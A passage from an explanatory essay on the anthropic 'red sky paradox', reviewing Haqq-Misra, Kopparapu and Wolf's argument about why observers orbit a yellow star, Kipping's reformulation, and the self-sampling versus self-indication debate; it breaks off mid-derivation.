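# Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf on why we orbit a yellow star

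## The puzzle of our yellow star and the answer given in 2018

The Sun is a yellow dwarf, or G dwarf, a star that burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years. Most stars are red dwarfs, or M dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer and shine for far longer. Both kinds have rocky planets at distances where water could stay liquid. Why do the only observers we know of live under a yellow sun? An observer here is a being that can ask where and when it exists, which excludes bacteria. The question belongs partly to astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, because the answer may lie in how red dwarfs affect their planets, and partly to anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist where they do.

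*Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf, 2017) answers that our position is an ordinary coincidence. The article appeared online in May 2017 and in the 2018 volume of the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf found nothing odd about orbiting a G dwarf when they considered only the stars shining today. Our position became unlikely only when they counted the whole future of the stars, and even then the odds were roughly one in a hundred, about as common as ambidexterity. They call this "only the sort of chance event that we expect to occur regularly."

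They then added a second and weaker claim, that our position gives "corroborating evidence" to theorists who already doubt that M-dwarf planets suit life. They held that our yellow sun does not force anyone to conclude that red dwarfs are barren, though it is easy to mistake that conclusion for their whole argument. The earth scientist David Waltham had made a bolder argument a few months earlier. In *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability* (2017), he concluded that Earth would be an extremely atypical inhabited world unless stars below 0.65 solar masses make poor hosts. NASA, which helped to fund the 2018 paper, made the opposite mistake in a short notice saying that observers like us are more likely around smaller stars. The paper's abstract names mid-G to early-K dwarfs as the likeliest place (K dwarfs are the orange stars between G and M). Sciworthy's popular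 account, *Why is the Sun Yellow?*, is more reliable.

### The stars and their planets

According to the figures Haqq-Misra and colleagues used, G dwarfs like the Sun make up 7% of the stars in our galaxy, K dwarfs 12%, and M dwarfs (red dwarfs) 77%. So there are eleven red dwarfs for every G dwarf. Other counts differ by a few percentage points, but the differences aren't important.

Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf assumed lifetimes of 10 billion years for a G dwarf, 100 billion for a K dwarf and up to 10 trillion for an M dwarf. The last two are generous. Universe Today's *The Perfect Stars to Search for Life On Their Planets* cites NASA and ESA figures of 15 to 45 billion years for K dwarfs. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2017) themselves used much shorter lifetimes in a book chapter, *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time*, with 20 to 30 billion years for K dwarfs and 50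 to 100 billion or longer for M dwarfs. M dwarf lifetimes vary widely because the class runs from about a tenth of the Sun's mass to about half of it. Kipping (2021), in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, gives a lifetime of about 100 billion years for a star of half the Sun's mass and about 10 trillion for the very smallest. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so no M dwarf has yet run out of fuel.

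These facts raise two puzzles. The first, which Kipping named the red sky paradox, is that we do not orbit a red dwarf, although most stars are red dwarfs. The second, the earliness puzzle, is that we have appeared in roughly the first thousandth of the some 10 trillion years that stars will shine. The puzzles are closely connected because red dwarfs will supply nearly all the starlight in later ages. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, calls them two sides of the same coin.

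Both puzzles arise only if red dwarfs have suitable planets, meaning rocky ones in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a rocky planet could keep liquid water on its surface. When Haqq-Misra and colleagues wrote, counts from the Kepler space telescope suggested that about 20% of M dwarfs (red dwarfs) and about 22% of G and K dwarfs had such planets. In a footnote they mentioned lower estimates of 2% and 6.4%, and if either is right for stars like the Sun, the puzzle gets worse.

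Later work is consistent with "about equal", but only as a rough statement. *No Evidence for More Earth-sized Planets in the Habitable Zone* (2023) revises the Kepler rate for M dwarfs to 8.6%, with an error range from under 1% to more than 26%, and finds no sign that the rate is higher than around hotter stars. A survey by Pinamonti and colleagues, which appears in *Are We There Yet?* (2025), put an upper limit of 23% on the M-dwarf rate. For the smaller M dwarfs, *TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley* (2026) uses data from NASA's TESS satellite to estimate about 0.14 Earth-sized planets per star in a generously drawn habitable zone. In a stricter zone the survey found none, which still allows as many as one star in three to have such a planet. All these results are compatible with M dwarfs having somewhat fewer such planets per star than G dwarfs. But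 M dwarfs outnumber G dwarfs by eleven to one, so they would have more of these planets in total even if their rate were five times lower.

A much steeper shortage of planets around small stars would explain why we orbit a yellow one, and one earlier answer relied on this. Whitmire (2020), in *The Habitability of Large Elliptical Galaxies*, recounts a calculation that Whitmire and Matese published in 2009. Simulations of planet formation had suggested that the chance of a sizeable planet in the habitable zone rises with about the cube of the star's mass. By that rule, a star with a fifth of the Sun's mass has less than a hundredth of the Sun's chance, and the Sun is typical. The best host is a star slightly smaller than ours, and two thirds of the likeliest hosts are G stars or the larger K stars. The TESS estimate is hard to reconcile with such a steep decline.

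### The chance of life over cosmic time

The question that Haqq-Misra and colleagues set out to answer came from a paper of the year before. Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculated how the chance of life is spread over the whole history of the stars, from the first ones about 30 million years after the Big Bang to the death of the last. They took a volume of space that expands along with the universe, so that it always holds the same matter, and wrote the probability of life per unit time as

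$$\frac{dP}{dt}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\int_0^t dt'\int dm\;\xi(m)\,\dot\rho_*(t',m)\,\eta_{\rm Earth}(m)\,p({\rm life}|{\rm HZ})\,g(t-t',m)$$

Here $\dot\rho_*$ is the rate at which stars form at time $t'$, and $\xi(m)$ is the share of them with mass $m$. The factor $\eta_{\rm Earth}$ is the chance that such a star has an Earth-mass planet in its habitable zone, and $p({\rm life}|{\rm HZ})$ is the chance that such a planet has life. The last factor, $g$, equals one while the star is shining and zero afterwards. Dividing by $N$ makes the total probability one.

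Loeb and colleagues had no good way to determine how the planet factor and the life factor vary with a star's mass, so they held both constant. Constants cancel when one divides by $N$, so their result shows when and around which stars life would be concentrated if every star were an equally good host, but not how common life is. They assumed that future star formation dies away over about 50 billion years as galaxies use up their gas. A faster decline, over 20 billion years, made no noticeable difference.

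The factor $g$ has the largest effect on the result of this formula. A star counts for as long as it shines, so its weight is proportional to its lifetime. Under the paper's lifetime formula, a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass shines for about 6.7 trillion years, so it counts as much as about 670 stars like the Sun. Such low-mass stars are also far more common than Sun-like ones.

Loeb and colleagues found that the probability of life peaks around stars of about a tenth of a solar mass, ten trillion years from now, and that the chance of life occurring at or before the present is at most 0.1%. How early we appear to be depends almost entirely on whether small stars are included. When they included only stars close to the Sun's mass, the peak fell at the present. Including stars down to a quarter of a solar mass moved it a hundred times further into the future.

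Loeb and colleagues considered 0.1% a conservative figure. If life needs a series of unlikely events to begin, or if we weight planets by how many observers live on them, the probability shifts even further into the future. They asked why we find ourselves near a star like the Sun now rather than near a smaller star in the far future. They left open two possible answers, that "rare events do happen" and that the surroundings of small stars are hazardous to life.

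Other writers have been more willing to choose an answer. Whitmire took the same 0.1% as strong statistical evidence that technological life is rare around M dwarfs. In *Is Life Most Likely Around Sun-like Stars?*, Lingam and Loeb (2017) added the effects of stellar winds and ultraviolet light and concluded that most M dwarfs are unlikely to host life. They judged our own position "slightly unusual, but not significantly anomalous." A decade after posing the question, Loeb favoured the explanation that red dwarfs are hazardous to life, in The Debrief's *Why Did Life Emerge Around a Sun-Like Star at This Moment*. A red dwarf's habitable zone is so close to the star that tides tend to keep one side of a planet always facing it, and the star's flares can strip away the planet's atmosphere.

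### Likelihoods and Bayes factors

So some people have seen this small number as unremarkable, while others have used it to dismiss most of the stars in the galaxy as homes for life. We can't tell who is right from the number alone, as the example of a coin shows.

Suppose a coin comes up heads three times in a row. The probability of this is 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads. These probabilities are the likelihoods of the two hypotheses, and their ratio is the Bayes factor, here 8 in favour of the two-headed coin. The Bayes factor determines how far we should shift our opinion, but our final opinion also depends on where we began. If one coin in a million has two heads, the odds of holding such a coin after three heads are still only about eight in a million. After seventy heads, the Bayes factor exceeds 10²¹, which is enough to outweigh almost any starting opinion.

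Haqq-Misra and colleagues used nearly the same example, but considered only a fair coin. They wrote that three heads are not alarming, since events with a chance of 1/8 happen every day, while seventy heads would show that someone had rigged the experiment. The blogger telescoper (2017), in *Yellow Stars, Red Stars and Bayesian Inference*, objected that this is not Bayesian reasoning, because it deals with the probability of outcomes and never with the probability of rival hypotheses. The blogger then gave up on the paper, which was hasty, but the objection is right and applies well beyond the coin example.

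Suppose, using made-up figures, that the chance of a yellow sun is 1 in 100 if red dwarfs are good hosts and 1 in 2 if they are barren. The Bayes factor is then 50 in favour of barren red dwarfs, even though one-in-a-hundred events happen all the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that red dwarfs are barren should now put it at about 85%. Someone who started at one in a thousand should still be below 5%. The paper's main claim, that the fluke is an ordinary one, concerns only the 1 in 100, while its second claim, about corroborating evidence, requires comparing the two probabilities.

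### Random observers and the two premises

To speak of the "chance" of a yellow sun, one has to imagine a draw of some kind, though none took place. The usual device is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2002. Under SSA, one should reason as if one were a random pick from all the observers in one's reference class who actually exist, whether in the past, present or future.

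If a hundred people wake in identical closed rooms, ninety with doors painted red on the outside and ten with doors painted blue, a person who knows only this should be 90% confident that their door is red. If there are also nine hundred rooms with blue doors and a cat in each, the answer depends on whether cats belong to the reference class, the set of beings one treats oneself as drawn from. If they do, 910 of the 1,000 occupants are behind blue doors, and the person should be 91% confident that their door is blue. If they don't, the person should still be 90% confident that it is red.

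Haqq-Misra and colleagues based their argument on two premises that they did not try to prove. Under the first, P1, which applies the SSA to stars, we should treat our existence around a G dwarf as a random sample from all observers in G-, K- and M-dwarf systems. They left out hotter stars because they held that evolution needs at least a few billion years of steady light. They also warned against hastily using the SSA to conclude from our yellow sun that most observers have one. They thought planet counts suggested otherwise, so they used P1 to work out how surprising our position is, given some view of where observers live. P1 also assumes that Earth is not the only inhabited planet in all of space and time. If it is, they noted, Bayesian methods are not meaningful here.

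P1 refers to "all observers", so Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf had to define who counts as one. P2 includes anyone with the cognitive ability to comprehend modern scholarly information. They offered this as a working definition for this one question, not as a solution to the general problem of reference classes. They modelled it on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where in practice only civilisations with radio transmitters count, but they preferred a test of cognition to one of technology. The class therefore includes a person who has never studied astronomy, provided that a competent teacher could explain it to them. It also includes our ancestors back to about the beginning of the genus *Homo*, and any extraterrestrials with whom we could hold a conversation.

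The class excludes earlier hominids, giraffes, plants and rocks. The authors mention an argument by Standish (2013) that shows why the choice of class matters. Ants vastly outnumber people, so being born human would be extremely unlikely if ants were in our class. Standish concluded that ants are not conscious. Under P2, a red dwarf's planet covered in microbes, or even in forest, does not add to the count. The lead author used a broader class in *Does the evolution of complex life depend on the stellar spectral energy* (Haqq-Misra, 2019), describing it as all planets with complex life, which would include a planet with fungi but no intelligent life.

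P2 doesn't limit when an observer lives, and the puzzle across time depends on this. An astronomer born beside a red dwarf five trillion years from now would belong to the class just as Galileo does. Late in the paper, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf wondered whether beings so far in the future would be observers in our sense, and concluded that if they would not, we should expect to find ourselves orbiting a yellow sun now.

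## The calculation, its faults and Kipping's repair

Haqq-Misra and colleagues had to estimate where observers live while knowing of only one inhabited planet. They assumed that observers are spread in proportion to habitable space, and they measured that space by the width of the habitable zone. A star type's share of all observers is then its number of stars times this width, divided by the total for all three types:

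$$P(i|L)=\frac{N_i\,HZ_i}{N_G HZ_G+N_K HZ_K+N_M HZ_M}$$

Here $L$ means that a planet has observers, $N_i$ is the number of stars of type $i$, and $HZ_i$ is the width of their habitable zone.

The widths come from climate models, which set the limits of the zone in terms of starlight. Around a G dwarf, a planet can keep its water if it gets between 0.35 and 1.1 times the light that Earth gets. Light thins out with the square of the distance, so a planet receiving light $F$ from a star of luminosity $l$ must be at a distance of $\sqrt{l/F}$. For the Sun this puts the edges at 0.95 and 1.69 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun), and the zone is 0.74 AU wide. An M dwarf's planets can tolerate a wider range of light, from 0.25 to 1.5 times Earth's. But Haqq-Misra and colleagues took an M dwarf to be a hundred times dimmer than the Sun, which brings everything ten times closer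 in, and its zone is only 0.12 AU wide. (The published sum for this width has 0.35 where it should have 0.25, but the result is right.)

To cover the whole history of the stars, they also multiplied each type by its lifetime. The results are as follows.

| Star type | Share of stars | Zone width (AU) | Assumed lifetime (years) | Share of observers today | Share across all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
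| G dwarf | 7% | 0.74 | 10 billion | 0.29 | 0.00056 |
| K dwarf | 12% | 0.30 | 100 billion | 0.20 | 0.0039 |
| M dwarf | 77% | 0.12 | 10 trillion | 0.51 | 0.99 |

So about half of today's observers have a red sun and 29% have a yellow one. Across all time, about one observer in 1,800 has a yellow sun.

These shares look like the answer to the paper's title question, but Haqq-Misra and colleagues went one step further. They used Bayes' theorem to turn the chance that an inhabited planet orbits a given type of star into the chance that a planet of that type of star is inhabited. They then compared M dwarfs with G dwarfs:

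$$\frac{P(L|M)}{P(L|G)}=\frac{N_G}{N_M}\cdot\frac{P(M|L)}{P(G|L)}$$

This gives 0.16 today and 160 across all time. They repeated the exercise on the assumption that M dwarfs have no observers at all, and reached four conclusions:

- C1: If all three types are equally good hosts, our place around a G dwarf today is to be expected, and we were about 90% less likely to be around an M dwarf.
- C2: If M dwarfs are poor hosts, our place today is again to be expected, and a K dwarf was a little under half as likely.
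- C3: If all three types are equally good hosts, then across all time our place is unlikely, and an M dwarf was over a hundred times likelier.
- C4: If M dwarfs are poor hosts, then across all time our place is a slight fluke, and a K dwarf was about four times likelier.

Only C3 looks troubling, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues argued that even this needs no special explanation, comparing it to having red hair, as about 1% of people do. They would consider accepting odds as long as 1 in 10,000, which they gave as roughly the odds of having perfect pitch. If the answer had been 1 in 10²², they would have given up either their assumptions about where observers live or anthropic reasoning itself.

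### Odds per star and odds per observer

The trouble is in the last step. If we put the formula for the shares into the formula for the odds, we get

$$\frac{P(L|M)}{P(L|G)}=\frac{N_G}{N_M}\cdot\frac{N_M HZ_M}{N_G HZ_G}=\frac{HZ_M}{HZ_G}=\frac{0.12}{0.74}\approx 0.16$$

The puzzle was why we don't orbit a red dwarf when there are eleven of them for every G dwarf, but the numbers of stars cancel in the calculation. The odds would still be 0.16 if there were a million red dwarfs for every G dwarf.

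The formula compares one M dwarf with one G dwarf. Suppose a country has one city of a million people and 5,000 villages of a thousand people each. The city has far more residents than any one village, but a randomly chosen citizen is five times as likely to live in a village as in the city. Under premise P1, we treat ourselves as random observers, like the citizen, so the number of stars of each type matters.

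Under P1, we should compare the shares in the table. The ratio of M-dwarf observers to G-dwarf observers is 0.51 to 0.29 today, or about 1.8, and about 1,800 across all time. This is only a check of the paper's arithmetic using its own figures, separate from the published objections discussed below.

C1 therefore fails as an answer to the title question. On the paper's model, an observer living today is nearly twice as likely to have a red sun as a yellow one. The 29% chance of a yellow sun doesn't make our position strange, but it isn't what C1 states. C3 errs in the other direction, understating the anomaly by a factor of eleven. The corrected figure of 1 in 1,800 is still within the 1 in 10,000 that Haqq-Misra and colleagues were willing to consider, though it is much less likely than having red hair. The K-dwarf figures change less. A K dwarf should be about 0.7 times as likely as a G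 dwarf in C2, and about seven times as likely in C4.

The odds per star are still useful for deciding where to look for other observers. An astronomer with limited telescope time has to choose individual stars, and the abundance of M dwarfs doesn't improve the odds for any one of them. On this model, a G dwarf is about six times as likely as an M dwarf to host observers.

### The missing comparison

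Even if we knew the correct size of the fluke, we would not know what to conclude from it. The cosmologist Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper, objected only to the coin example, which he called frequentist rather than Bayesian. He declined to comment on the paper's conclusions, but its main argument has the same fault.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues wrote that we essentially never expect to observe events with a chance of 1 in 10²². But tossing a coin seventy times always produces a sequence nearly that improbable. Any particular jumble of heads and tails is as improbable as seventy heads. We suspect cheating only when we see seventy heads because a rival hypothesis, that the coin has two heads, would make that result certain.

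The paper's figures allow a proper comparison. Across all time, the chance of a yellow sun is 0.00056 if M dwarfs are good hosts and 0.13 if they are barren. Dividing the second by the first gives a Bayes factor of about 230 in favour of barren M dwarfs. Someone who initially gave that hypothesis a 10% chance should now give it about 96%, while someone who started at one in a thousand should give it only about 19%. If we consider only observers alive today, the chances are 0.29 and 0.59, and the Bayes factor is just 2.

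So if P1 is true and we count the whole future, the paper's secondary claim, that our yellow sun gives "corroborating evidence" against M dwarfs, is stronger than it appears. Kipping later made a comparison of this kind with a fuller model in *Solar Hegemony*. All of this still depends on the shares, which have problems too.

### Kipping's two objections

Kipping (2021), in *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, raised two objections to the 2018 paper's calculation of the shares. One is that the width of the habitable zone is a poor proxy for the number of habitable planets. Planets are not spread evenly through space, so a zone six times as wide need not contain six times as many. Kipping pointed out that the abundance of planets differs between star types, and that we have no reason to think their composition, moons or rate of impacts are the same either.

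Haqq-Misra and colleagues themselves gave a good example of the problem, the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1, which has seven planets within 0.063 AU, about half the width they assigned to an M dwarf's habitable zone. They described their calculations as illustrative and expected better planet counts to replace them. But they already had the Kepler rates of 20% for M dwarfs and 22% for G and K dwarfs. With these rates in place of the widths, M-dwarf observers outnumber G-dwarf observers today by ten to one. Across all time, about one observer in 10,000 has a yellow sun, which is at the limit of what they were willing to consider.

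Kipping's other objection is that the chance of observers can't keep growing in proportion to a star's lifetime. Suppose an Earth around a Sun-like star has a 5% chance of ever producing observers, and that M dwarfs live a hundred times longer. Proportional growth would give an Earth around an M dwarf a 500% chance, which is impossible. The real chance should level off as it approaches 100%.

Despite this objection, the shares in the 2018 paper do add up to one, so it contains no impossible probability. Weighting by lifetime would also be reasonable if a planet could produce one civilisation after another, because the expected number of civilisations has no upper limit. But it gives the wrong answer for the chance that a planet produces observers at least once, which is what Kipping set out to calculate.

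### The replacement for lifetime weighting

Kipping treated the whole path from chemistry to intelligence as a single event that occurs at a constant average rate $\lambda$ while the star shines. Let the star's lifetime be $T$, and divide it into $n$ short intervals. The chance that intelligence appears in any one interval is about $\lambda T/n$, so the chance that it appears in none of them is $(1-\lambda T/n)^n$. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches $e^{-\lambda T}$. The chance that intelligence appears at least once is therefore

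$$P=1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

This is zero for a star with no lifetime and approaches one as the lifetime grows. In Kipping's example, a 5% chance corresponds to $\lambda T\approx 0.051$. A star that lives a hundred times longer has $\lambda T\approx 5.1$, so its planet's chance is 99.4% rather than 500%.

To find the chance that observers like us would have a Sun-like star, Kipping multiplied each probability by the number of stars and divided by the total. He grouped F, G and K dwarfs together as Sun-like (F dwarfs are somewhat larger and hotter than the Sun), so his question is why our sun isn't red, not why it is yellow. He also assumed that habitable planets are about equally common around both groups. M dwarfs are 4.97 times as numerous as the Sun-like group. The mean lifetimes are 651 billion years for M dwarfs and 31 billion for Sun-like stars, a figure that the long-lived K dwarfs pull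 up. This gives

$$P({\rm FGK}|I)=\frac{1-e^{-31\lambda}}{(1-e^{-31\lambda})+4.97\,(1-e^{-651\lambda})}$$

where $I$ means that intelligence has appeared and $\lambda$ is the rate per billion years. Since nobody knows $\lambda$, it is worth trying several values.

If intelligence is very rare, both exponents are tiny, and $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ is almost exactly $\lambda T$. The rate cancels, leaving 31/(31 + 4.97 × 651), or about 1 in 100. This is the same as the 2018 lifetime weighting, because no planet's chance is close to 1. Kipping's correction therefore makes no difference when intelligence is very rare, which is also when our position is most surprising.

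If $\lambda$ is 0.01 per billion years, a planet orbiting a Sun-like star has a 27% chance of producing intelligence, and one orbiting an M dwarf has a chance of more than 99%. The M dwarf lasts 21 times as long, but its planet is less than four times as likely to produce intelligence. Our chance of orbiting a Sun-like star is then about 1 in 20.

If intelligence is common, nearly every habitable planet produces it, so a star's longer lifetime gives no advantage. Our chance of orbiting a yellow star then depends only on the numbers of stars of each type, and is 1/5.97, or about 1 in 6.

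The rare case gives about 1 in 100, as C3 did, but the agreement is partly luck, because two errors in the 2018 paper nearly cancel. The paper gave every M dwarf the 10-trillion-year lifetime of the very smallest ones, which made our position look stranger, and it compared single stars rather than observers, which made it look less strange. If we put Kipping's mean lifetime of 651 billion years into the 2018 formula and compare observers, the G-dwarf share comes to roughly 1 in 120.

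In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping acknowledged that his model ignores when stars form and averages their lifetimes crudely. A red dwarf of half the Sun's mass shines for only about 100 billion years, so at $\lambda$ = 0.01 intelligence has a 63% chance of appearing on its planet, not 99%. The model also counts planets on which intelligence appears, while P1 counts observers, so a planet whose inhabitants last for a trillion years gets the same weight as one whose inhabitants die out in a century. If long-lived stars have long-lived civilisations, M dwarfs regain the advantage that Kipping took away.

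### Four ways out of the paradox

Kipping listed four resolutions of the red sky paradox, which can be combined. For the last three, he calculated how large the effect must be to make a Sun-like star at least as likely as an M dwarf, a modest target.

Resolution I is that we orbit a yellow star by chance. This makes us a 1-in-100 outlier if intelligence is rare and a 1-in-6 outlier if it is common. Kipping found neither version satisfying. He thought the rare version conflicts with the Copernican principle, the working assumption that our place in the universe is typical. He argued that the common version makes it harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, and that it is in tension with how long intelligence took to appear on Earth.

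Earth's history is consistent with intelligence being rare, but it is only weak evidence for it. From the 4.4 billion years that intelligence took to appear here, Kipping calculated a 50% probability that $\lambda$ is below 0.26 per billion years, with values near zero the most favoured. But even at 0.26, a Sun-like star's planet is almost certain to produce intelligence, and our chance of orbiting such a star is already 1 in 6. There is therefore a 50% probability that $\lambda$ is high enough to leave little of the paradox. The absence of any sign of other civilisations is better evidence that intelligence is rare.

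In resolution II, intelligence develops more slowly around M dwarfs. The rate would have to be at least a hundred times lower than around Sun-like stars if intelligence is rare, and lower still if it is common. If intelligence emerges once per billion years around Sun-like stars, the rate around M dwarfs would have to be about 3,000 times lower. Kipping mentioned possible causes including flares, the collapse of atmospheres on planets with a permanent night side, and a shortage of Jupiter-sized companions. He doubted that any mission we can now conceive of could test this resolution directly.

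In resolution III, M-dwarf planets are suitable for complex life for at most a fifth as long as planets around Sun-like stars, or about 6 billion years. That is only about 1% of an average M dwarf's lifetime, so this resolution requires the same hundredfold reduction as resolution II. Kipping proposed that the early brightness of M dwarfs could shorten the window. A young M dwarf is much brighter than it will be later, and small ones can stay that way for up to about 2.5 billion years. The early heat may permanently ruin the planets that would later be in the habitable zone, while planets farther out are warm enough for life only until the star dims. The James Webb Space Telescope could support this idea by finding that planets in the habitable zones of M dwarfs are consistently runaway greenhouses.

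In resolution IV, M dwarfs have fewer habitable planets. They would need at least a hundred times fewer per star if intelligence is rare, but only five times fewer if it is common. When intelligence is rare, the result depends on the product of the number of planets, the rate and the length of the window, so the hundredfold reduction can be split among these factors. For example, ten times fewer planets, each with a tenth of the rate, would be enough.

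Planet counts bear directly on resolution IV. Kipping cited rates of 16% for M dwarfs and 37% for Sun-like stars, but the uncertainties are too large to show a clear difference. The 16% came from a 2015 survey that Haqq-Misra and colleagues also used. According to *No Evidence for More Earth-sized Planets in the Habitable Zone*, once the Gaia satellite had measured the stars more accurately, none of the survey's Earth-sized planets remained in the habitable zone of a cool star. The revised rate for M dwarfs could be as low as 0.36%, about a hundredth of the figure for Sun-like stars, so a hundredfold shortage is only just compatible with the Kepler data. *Are We There Yet?* compares estimates that use the same definition of a habitable planet and finds no clear trend with stellar type.

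Kipping noted that Kepler had hardly observed the smallest M dwarfs, which are the most numerous, so a shortage of planets around them might have gone unnoticed. *TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley* covers these stars, and the error range of its estimate goes no lower than about 0.05 Earth-sized planets per star in the generous zone. That makes a hundredfold shortage of planets unlikely, though a fivefold one is still possible. But by "habitable" Kipping meant a planet that would produce intelligence given unlimited time, and a count of Earth-sized planets includes any bare rocks. The hundredfold version of resolution IV now depends mostly on how many of these planets are bare rocks.

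## Whether we may reason as randomly drawn observers

All of these calculations depend on premise P1, that we may treat ourselves as randomly drawn observers. If P1 is wrong, the argument fails even with better planet counts.

In a simple example, 100 observers live around G dwarfs, and either none (hypothesis H1) or 10,000 (H2) live around M dwarfs. Someone who thinks H1 and H2 equally likely then sees a yellow sun. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule behind P1, the chance of this is 1 on H1 and 100 in 10,100, or 1 in 101, on H2. The yellow sun therefore favours H1 by 101 to 1, and this person should conclude that M dwarfs almost certainly have no observers.

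### The self-indication assumption

Some philosophers and physicists add a second rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, one's own existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they predict. H2 has 101 times as many observers as H1, so SIA favours H2 by 101 to 1 before we consider the sun's colour. Observing a yellow sun then favours H1 by the same factor.

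| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observers around G dwarfs | 100 | 100 |
| Observers around M dwarfs | 0 | 10,000 |
| Relative weight from SIA | 1 | 101 |
| Chance of a yellow sun under SSA | 1 | 1/101 |
| Product | 1 | 1 |

The two factors cancel because the total number of observers, multiplied by the share with a yellow sun, is the number with a yellow sun, which is 100 on both hypotheses. Adding observers around red dwarfs doesn't change that number, so anyone who accepts both rules can learn nothing about red dwarfs from the fact that we orbit a yellow star.

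The cancellation fails if the hypotheses predict different numbers of observers around yellow stars. If H1 put all 10,100 observers around G dwarfs, the totals would be equal, SIA would favour neither hypothesis, and the 101 to 1 ratio would stand.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defended SIA with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You find that your room number is ten or lower. By SSA alone, heads is now 99% likely, because only one person in a hundred would have a number that low after tails. Olum replied that you should have started out 99% confident of tails, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads. Learning your room number then brings you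 back to even odds.

To support this starting point, Olum compared two experiments. In one, an experimenter draws her subjects at random from a huge pool, ten if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, so being chosen is good evidence for tails. In the other, she has promised you a place however the coin lands, so finding yourself in a room is no evidence either way. Olum held that our existence resembles the random draw, because nobody reserved a place for us. But this comparison treats us as if we had waited in a pool of possible people, most of whom never came to exist, and it is doubtful that such a pool existed.

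Olum also considered a case that the philosopher John Leslie had raised against SIA, and which closely resembles the red-dwarf argument. On one theory, planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. Suppose astronomers had proposed this before anyone knew the Sun's position, and then found the Sun in just that place. Most people would see this as strong support for the theory. Under SIA, the discovery only makes up for the theory's earlier disadvantage of predicting few observers, leaving it level with a theory on which planets are everywhere. Olum accepted this result while admitting that it is "quite counterintuitive". Anyone who uses SIA must likewise accept that our yellow sun counts against the idea that red dwarfs are inhabited, but only enough to cancel the support our existence gave that idea.

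### Doomsday and the presumptuous philosopher

The same cancellation is central to the dispute over the doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in the order of births as a random draw. In Olum's version, about 60 billion people have lived so far, and the human race will end after either 200 billion people or 200 trillion. Any particular place among the first 60 billion is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion. By this argument, someone who gave the shorter history a 1% chance should raise it to 91%. SIA multiplies the odds of the longer history by a thousand at the outset, which returns the estimate to 1%.

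Haqq-Misra and colleagues discussed the doomsday argument in the 2018 paper without endorsing its strong conclusions. But anyone who uses P1 to infer that red dwarfs are barren needs a reason not to use it to infer that the human race will end early. SIA would provide that reason, but accepting it would mean giving up the red-dwarf inference too.

SIA may not defeat every form of the doomsday argument. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, averaged over the ways observers might be spread through space and found that a preference for a larger total had no effect on the number expected locally. The forecast, about a 0.2% risk of global catastrophe per year, was the same under SIA and SSA. This doesn't obviously help the red-dwarf argument, which concerns the total across all stars rather than the fate of one species.

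The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Bostrom and Ćirković used it against Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. In the story, physicists have two equally well supported theories of everything. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple test when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

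Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a refutation of SIA. Olum accepted that the philosopher would be right if the two theories were equally credible beforehand, but suggested that a theory might deserve less credence the larger the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković answered with a second story, in which the universe is the same size under both theories and only the density of observers differs. The philosopher bets heavily on the theory with more observers, loses, and remains confident enough to repeat the bet. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, still considers SIA the better rule and argues that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion.

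The second story resembles the red-dwarf dispute, in which both sides agree about the stars but disagree about how many have observers. A believer in SIA who had never seen the sky would tell astronomers that red dwarfs are almost certainly inhabited, while a believer in SSA who has seen the sky would be equally confident that they are barren.

*Another presumptuous philosopher* (Haggstrom 2022) reverses Bostrom's story to make the same point against SSA. Humanity knows that it is alone and will survive until the end of time. Two theories differ only in how long that will be, and therefore in how many people will ever live. A believer in SSA declares the shorter history a trillion times more likely without waiting for the test. Each philosopher would accept the physicists' odds in the other's story. Haggstrom concludes that both rules have appalling consequences and suspects that we'll have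 to accept one of them somewhere.

Bostrom and Ćirković reject both SIA and the doomsday argument. In Bostrom's fuller theory, a person's reference class can change with what they know at a given moment, and SSA is correct only in special cases. This also weakens P1, because we would then need an argument for putting ourselves in the same class as observers around red dwarfs trillions of years from now.

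### Full indexical conditioning

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, tried to give the random draw a clearer basis. Their method, full indexical conditioning, uses everything that a particular reasoner knows, down to the name of a childhood pet. Call the reasoner Alice, and suppose that she lives under a yellow sun. Her evidence is that someone with exactly her memories exists, and that she is the one "selected" from all the observers there are. Let $N_G$ and $N_M$ be the numbers of observers around G and M dwarfs, and let each observer around a G dwarf have a tiny chance $\epsilon$ of matching Alice in every detail. The chance that she exists is then about $N_G\epsilon$, and the chance of selecting her from everyone is $1/(N_G+N_M)$. Multiplying these gives

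$$P=N_G\,\epsilon\times\frac{1}{N_G+N_M}\;\propto\;\frac{N_G}{N_G+N_M}$$

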